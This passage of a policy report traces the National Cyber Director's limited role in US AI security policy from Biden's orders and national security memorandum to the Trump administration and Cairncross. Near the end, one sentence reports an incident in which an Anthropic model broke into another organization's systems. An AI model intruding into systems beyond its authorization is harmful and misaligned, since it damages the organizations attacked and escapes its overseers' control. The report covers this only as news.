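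Experience requirements are also a barrier. In *White House pick for US cyber director spotlights hiring outside STEM* (Weisner, 2023), a Booz Allen consultant explained that most of the government's recent cyber hires had entered at a grade roughly equivalent to Army captain, which requires specialized experience. An agency that drops its degree requirement can therefore still exclude beginners.

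### The prediction about degrees

Coker linked AI to this policy in a July 2024 interview, CyberScoop's *Coker's top priorities*. He did not think people needed a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to contribute to cybersecurity, and predicted that they would need one even less as AI became more important. CyberScoop paraphrased the prediction and gave no reasons for it. He also said the most important cyber skills were critical thinking, agility and resisting complacency. He may have meant that AI would take over much of the technical work and leave the judgment to people, but that is a guess.

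One AIxCC finalist lends the idea some support. The FuzzingBrain team, one of the smallest in the contest, had AI write more than 90 percent of its system's code and finished fourth. AI reduced the programming its members had to do, but they were academics who knew the subject well, so their success does not show that AI can replace technical knowledge.

Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that AI patching needs oversight from skilled engineers who know the code. They argued that judging a complex patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, AI reduces the typing but leaves the part of the job that requires the most expertise. People can gain that expertise without a degree, so skills-based hiring still makes sense, but they still need a way to gain it.

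Coker's prediction is more plausible for other cyber work, such as training staff, writing policy or helping a town recover from an attack. It is harder to defend for beginners, many of whom learn by sorting through routine alerts and bug reports, the work that employers can most easily give to AI. Even if employers care less about degrees, they could still hire fewer newcomers, which would defeat much of the purpose of Coker's policy.

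## His office's part in AI policy and the handover of 2025

Hiring was also the only subject on which President Biden's main AI order required consultation with the National Cyber Director. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, when the office had only an acting head, and gave most of the security work to larger bodies such as the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security. He divided the work in much the same way in a national security memorandum in October 2024 and a cybersecurity order in January 2025.

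### Executive Order 14110

The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the director twice. It required the White House deputy chief of staff for policy to consult him about a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists. It also gave him a seat on the White House AI Council, which had 28 named members besides its chair. The council seat was the one assignment Coker had been able to name for Blumenthal at the hearing, so his short answer left out only the consultation on hiring.

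The Commerce Department had the strongest powers. Companies developing the most capable general-purpose models had to tell it how they protected the models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces. They also had to report test results, including whether a model could find software flaws and help exploit them. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

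Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. The White House had therefore identified this danger six months before ONCD left it out of the posture report's pages on AI, which makes the omission harder to excuse by saying that nobody foresaw the danger in 2024.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidance on developing AI securely. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and start work on measuring AI's harmful abilities, including in cybersecurity. NIST's guidance was voluntary, but it was the closest thing the administration had to a set of standards for building AI.

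The Department of Homeland Security was to adapt NIST's advice on AI risk for the operators of critical infrastructure. The national security adviser and the budget director would then coordinate steps to make suitable parts of the adapted advice mandatory. Biden gave Coker no role in this work, though Coker later argued that voluntary measures had not been enough for pipelines.

CISA, part of Homeland Security, helped agencies assess each year how the use of AI might expose infrastructure to failures and attacks. Homeland Security and the Defense Department each had to test the use of AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in government software, then report the results to the national security adviser.

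### Sullivan's memorandum

Biden had also told the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee the drafting of a memorandum on AI and national security. Sullivan presented it at the National Defense University on October 24, 2024. He thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the National Security Council for producing it, a list that did not include Coker's office.

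Sullivan gave a much fuller account of AI than Coker did in any of his main speeches. He said that AI was advancing unusually fast, that experts disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and that private companies rather than the government were leading it. He wanted policy that would work across that range of outcomes. He also warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage if rivals put theirs to use sooner.

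One of his concerns was theft. The memorandum made foreign threats to American AI companies a top intelligence priority and directed officials to give developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. Coker had proposed much the same for hospitals at his Senate hearing.

The National Cyber Director was one of the officials to whom Biden addressed the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its sections on protecting AI from foreign spies and managing the risks of AI models contain no task for him. Biden assigned that work as follows:

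- National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review intelligence priorities. The intelligence office also had to identify points in the AI supply chain that foreign states could disrupt.
- NIST's AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, it was to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether they could aid cyberattacks.
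- The NSA, where Coker had been executive director, had 120 days to develop classified tests of the same danger.
- CISA continued to help apply the Safety Institute's guidance to critical infrastructure. It was also one of four agencies that were to publish advice on known security weaknesses in AI systems.

A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI, so the public text cannot rule out some further role for Coker's office.

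It made sense to leave testing to NIST and the NSA, which had technical staff that ONCD, with about 80 people, could not match. But ONCD's size does not explain why Biden chose Sullivan and the deputy chief of staff to coordinate work on AI and national security. The law gave ONCD a coordinating role in cybersecurity and related emerging technology.

### Executive Order 14144

Biden signed his last major cybersecurity order, the *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation’s Cybersecurity* (2025), on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. Its section on AI was more practical than the posture report of eight months earlier. It gave the Energy Department 180 days after the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge to start a trial of AI for defending energy infrastructure. The trial could cover finding flaws, installing fixes automatically and spotting suspicious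 activity. The Defense Department had 270 days to set up its own program using advanced models for cyber defense.

The order also covered the security of AI systems, which ONCD had left out when it described AI as a trend. It directed NIST and three other bodies to prioritize research on the safety of AI-written code, the design of secure AI systems and recovery from incidents involving them. It gave the defense, homeland security and intelligence chiefs 150 days to start tracking flaws and break-ins in AI software through their existing systems for managing vulnerabilities.

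Again, none of the AI work went to the National Cyber Director. Biden did give him three other tasks:

- When CISA checked software suppliers' statements about their security practices, the director was to publish the results, naming the companies. Biden also encouraged him to refer failures to the attorney general.
- He had 120 days to study the ground systems that civilian agencies use for space operations.
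- He had the same time to recommend contract terms that would make the government's internet providers secure the routing of traffic.

These tasks fit the priorities Coker had set. His office had spent the year on software security and internet routing, and space systems had featured in the program for his DEF CON talk. Biden evidently trusted the office with difficult technical policy. The office had not specialized in AI, and Biden did not ask it to do so.

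### Neuberger, Easterly and unclear roles

Coker led federal cyber policy alongside Anne Neuberger of the National Security Council and Jen Easterly of CISA. There had been reports of acrimony between those two and his predecessor, Chris Inglis. In his July 2024 interview with CyberScoop, Coker called these relationships "the elephant in the room" and said partners nearly always wondered about them when they met him.

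Coker described his working relationships with Neuberger and Easterly as good. He spoke with Neuberger every week and had known her for years, though he said this did not mean they agreed "about everything." He also met Easterly weekly, and their three staffs talked constantly. He said his office did not have to be "first in line" if everyone was moving in the same direction. He relied on NIST for technical knowledge that most other agencies lacked, and gave memory-safe programming languages as an example.

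After leaving office, he was more critical. He told The Record that roles "are not clearly defined" and that officials had been effective but not efficient. The main problem was the boundary between his office and the National Security Council, but he also wanted clearer boundaries with CISA and the federal chief information officer. He denied wanting more power for himself. He also said his office had struggled to measure its own effectiveness because it wrote strategy and other agencies produced the results.

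The two accounts are compatible, since weekly meetings can keep colleagues on good terms while their staffs still duplicate work or wait for one another. But Coker was talking about cyber policy in general and did not mention AI. The three AI documents assigned responsibilities in some detail, so confusion over roles is a weak explanation for his office's small part in AI policy.

### Farewell speech, budgets and a last essay

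On January 7, 2025, Coker gave his farewell speech at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. He reviewed five hard problems his office had led work on: unsafe programming languages, internet routing, legal liability for software makers, overlapping regulations and the shortage of cyber workers. He mentioned AI only later in the speech, with quantum computing, as a problem still to solve.

He could report a measurable result on routing, at least. According to the White House text, a quarter of federal civilian internet addresses could use a more secure routing system a year earlier, and agreements that would allow its use now covered roughly 90 percent. The method already existed, and the government could start with addresses it owned. Most of the security problems AI posed in early 2025 had neither an existing method nor a starting point within the government's control, which may be one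 reason he left them for later.

Coker also wanted his successors to have more control over spending. "We need to give budget direction," he said that day, according to Defense One's *US has ‘a lot of work to do’ on network defenses*, because guidance alone was not enough. He did not want a bigger role in offensive operations, which he thought other agencies already handled well, and said the office had enough to do on defense. He did not connect the proposal to AI, but a director who could direct spending could have pressed agencies to pay for AI defenses even without a formal task in an AI order.

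His last essay in office came out on January 18, two days before the change of president. Coker (2025) wrote that advances in cyber, AI and uncrewed military vehicles had brought the country into a new strategic era, and that quantum computing was close behind. He said the government should address these opportunities and threats "now," but did not say what it should do about AI in particular.

The rest of the essay was about China and the protection of infrastructure. Besides Volt Typhoon, he cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, and called cyberspace a battlefield. He asked the country to give cybersecurity higher priority and fund it accordingly, especially in places that were "target rich and cyber poor." He did not mention the AI measures that Biden had ordered two days earlier.

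### What Trump kept and what he revoked

Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That removed the legal basis for the AI Council and the director's seat on it. Three days later, Trump ordered a review of actions agencies had taken under the rescinded order (*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). He left Executive Order 14144 in force but amended it in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306.

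Coker became Maryland's secretary of commerce. In his interview with The Record, while the Senate was considering his successor, he argued that national security and economic prosperity depend on each other. He also said the federal government was not protecting all Americans from foreign states' hackers, and that state and local governments lacked the resources to do it themselves. AI did not come up, even when the interviewer asked what he would have done with more time in office. He advised the next director to make cybersecurity a priority, clarify the office's role and work with other agencies.

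### AI security under Cairncross

Sean Cairncross took over in August 2025. He had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign aid agency. AI became a much larger part of the job than it had been for Coker. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that Cairncross helped the administration rethink its approach to AI security after powerful new models appeared.

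On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its aims included hardening government and private computer systems and protecting American technology from theft. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the defense of military, national security and civilian government systems first.

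The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in the order Trump had revoked. The new order seeks early government oversight of the most advanced models through voluntary cooperation and requires no license or advance approval. Biden had not required licenses either, but he had made companies report on their models. ONCD shares responsibility for carrying out the 2026 order with the NSA, CISA and others, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*.

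At a Washington conference on September 10, 2026, Cairncross said that AI had "dragged to the surface" security problems that organizations had neglected for decades, rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Coker could have said the same, since he had defended a strategy meant to work against any attacker using any technology.

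Cairncross spoke about AI with an urgency that Coker's remarks had lacked. He said that the United States and its allies were "buying time" to secure their systems, and that a country that fell behind would find it hard to catch up. The same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into another organization's systems.

Cairncross's departure became public on November 19, 2026. Geller reported that he had once been a close ally of Trump's but lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security. Trump made Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, acting director. Four days later, the White House said Trump would nominate her for the permanent post (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). A nominee cannot also be the acting director, so Davies became a senior adviser to the office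 while she awaited confirmation.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now also leads the office as acting director. He chairs a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, and a White House official cited that role as part of his cybersecurity experience.
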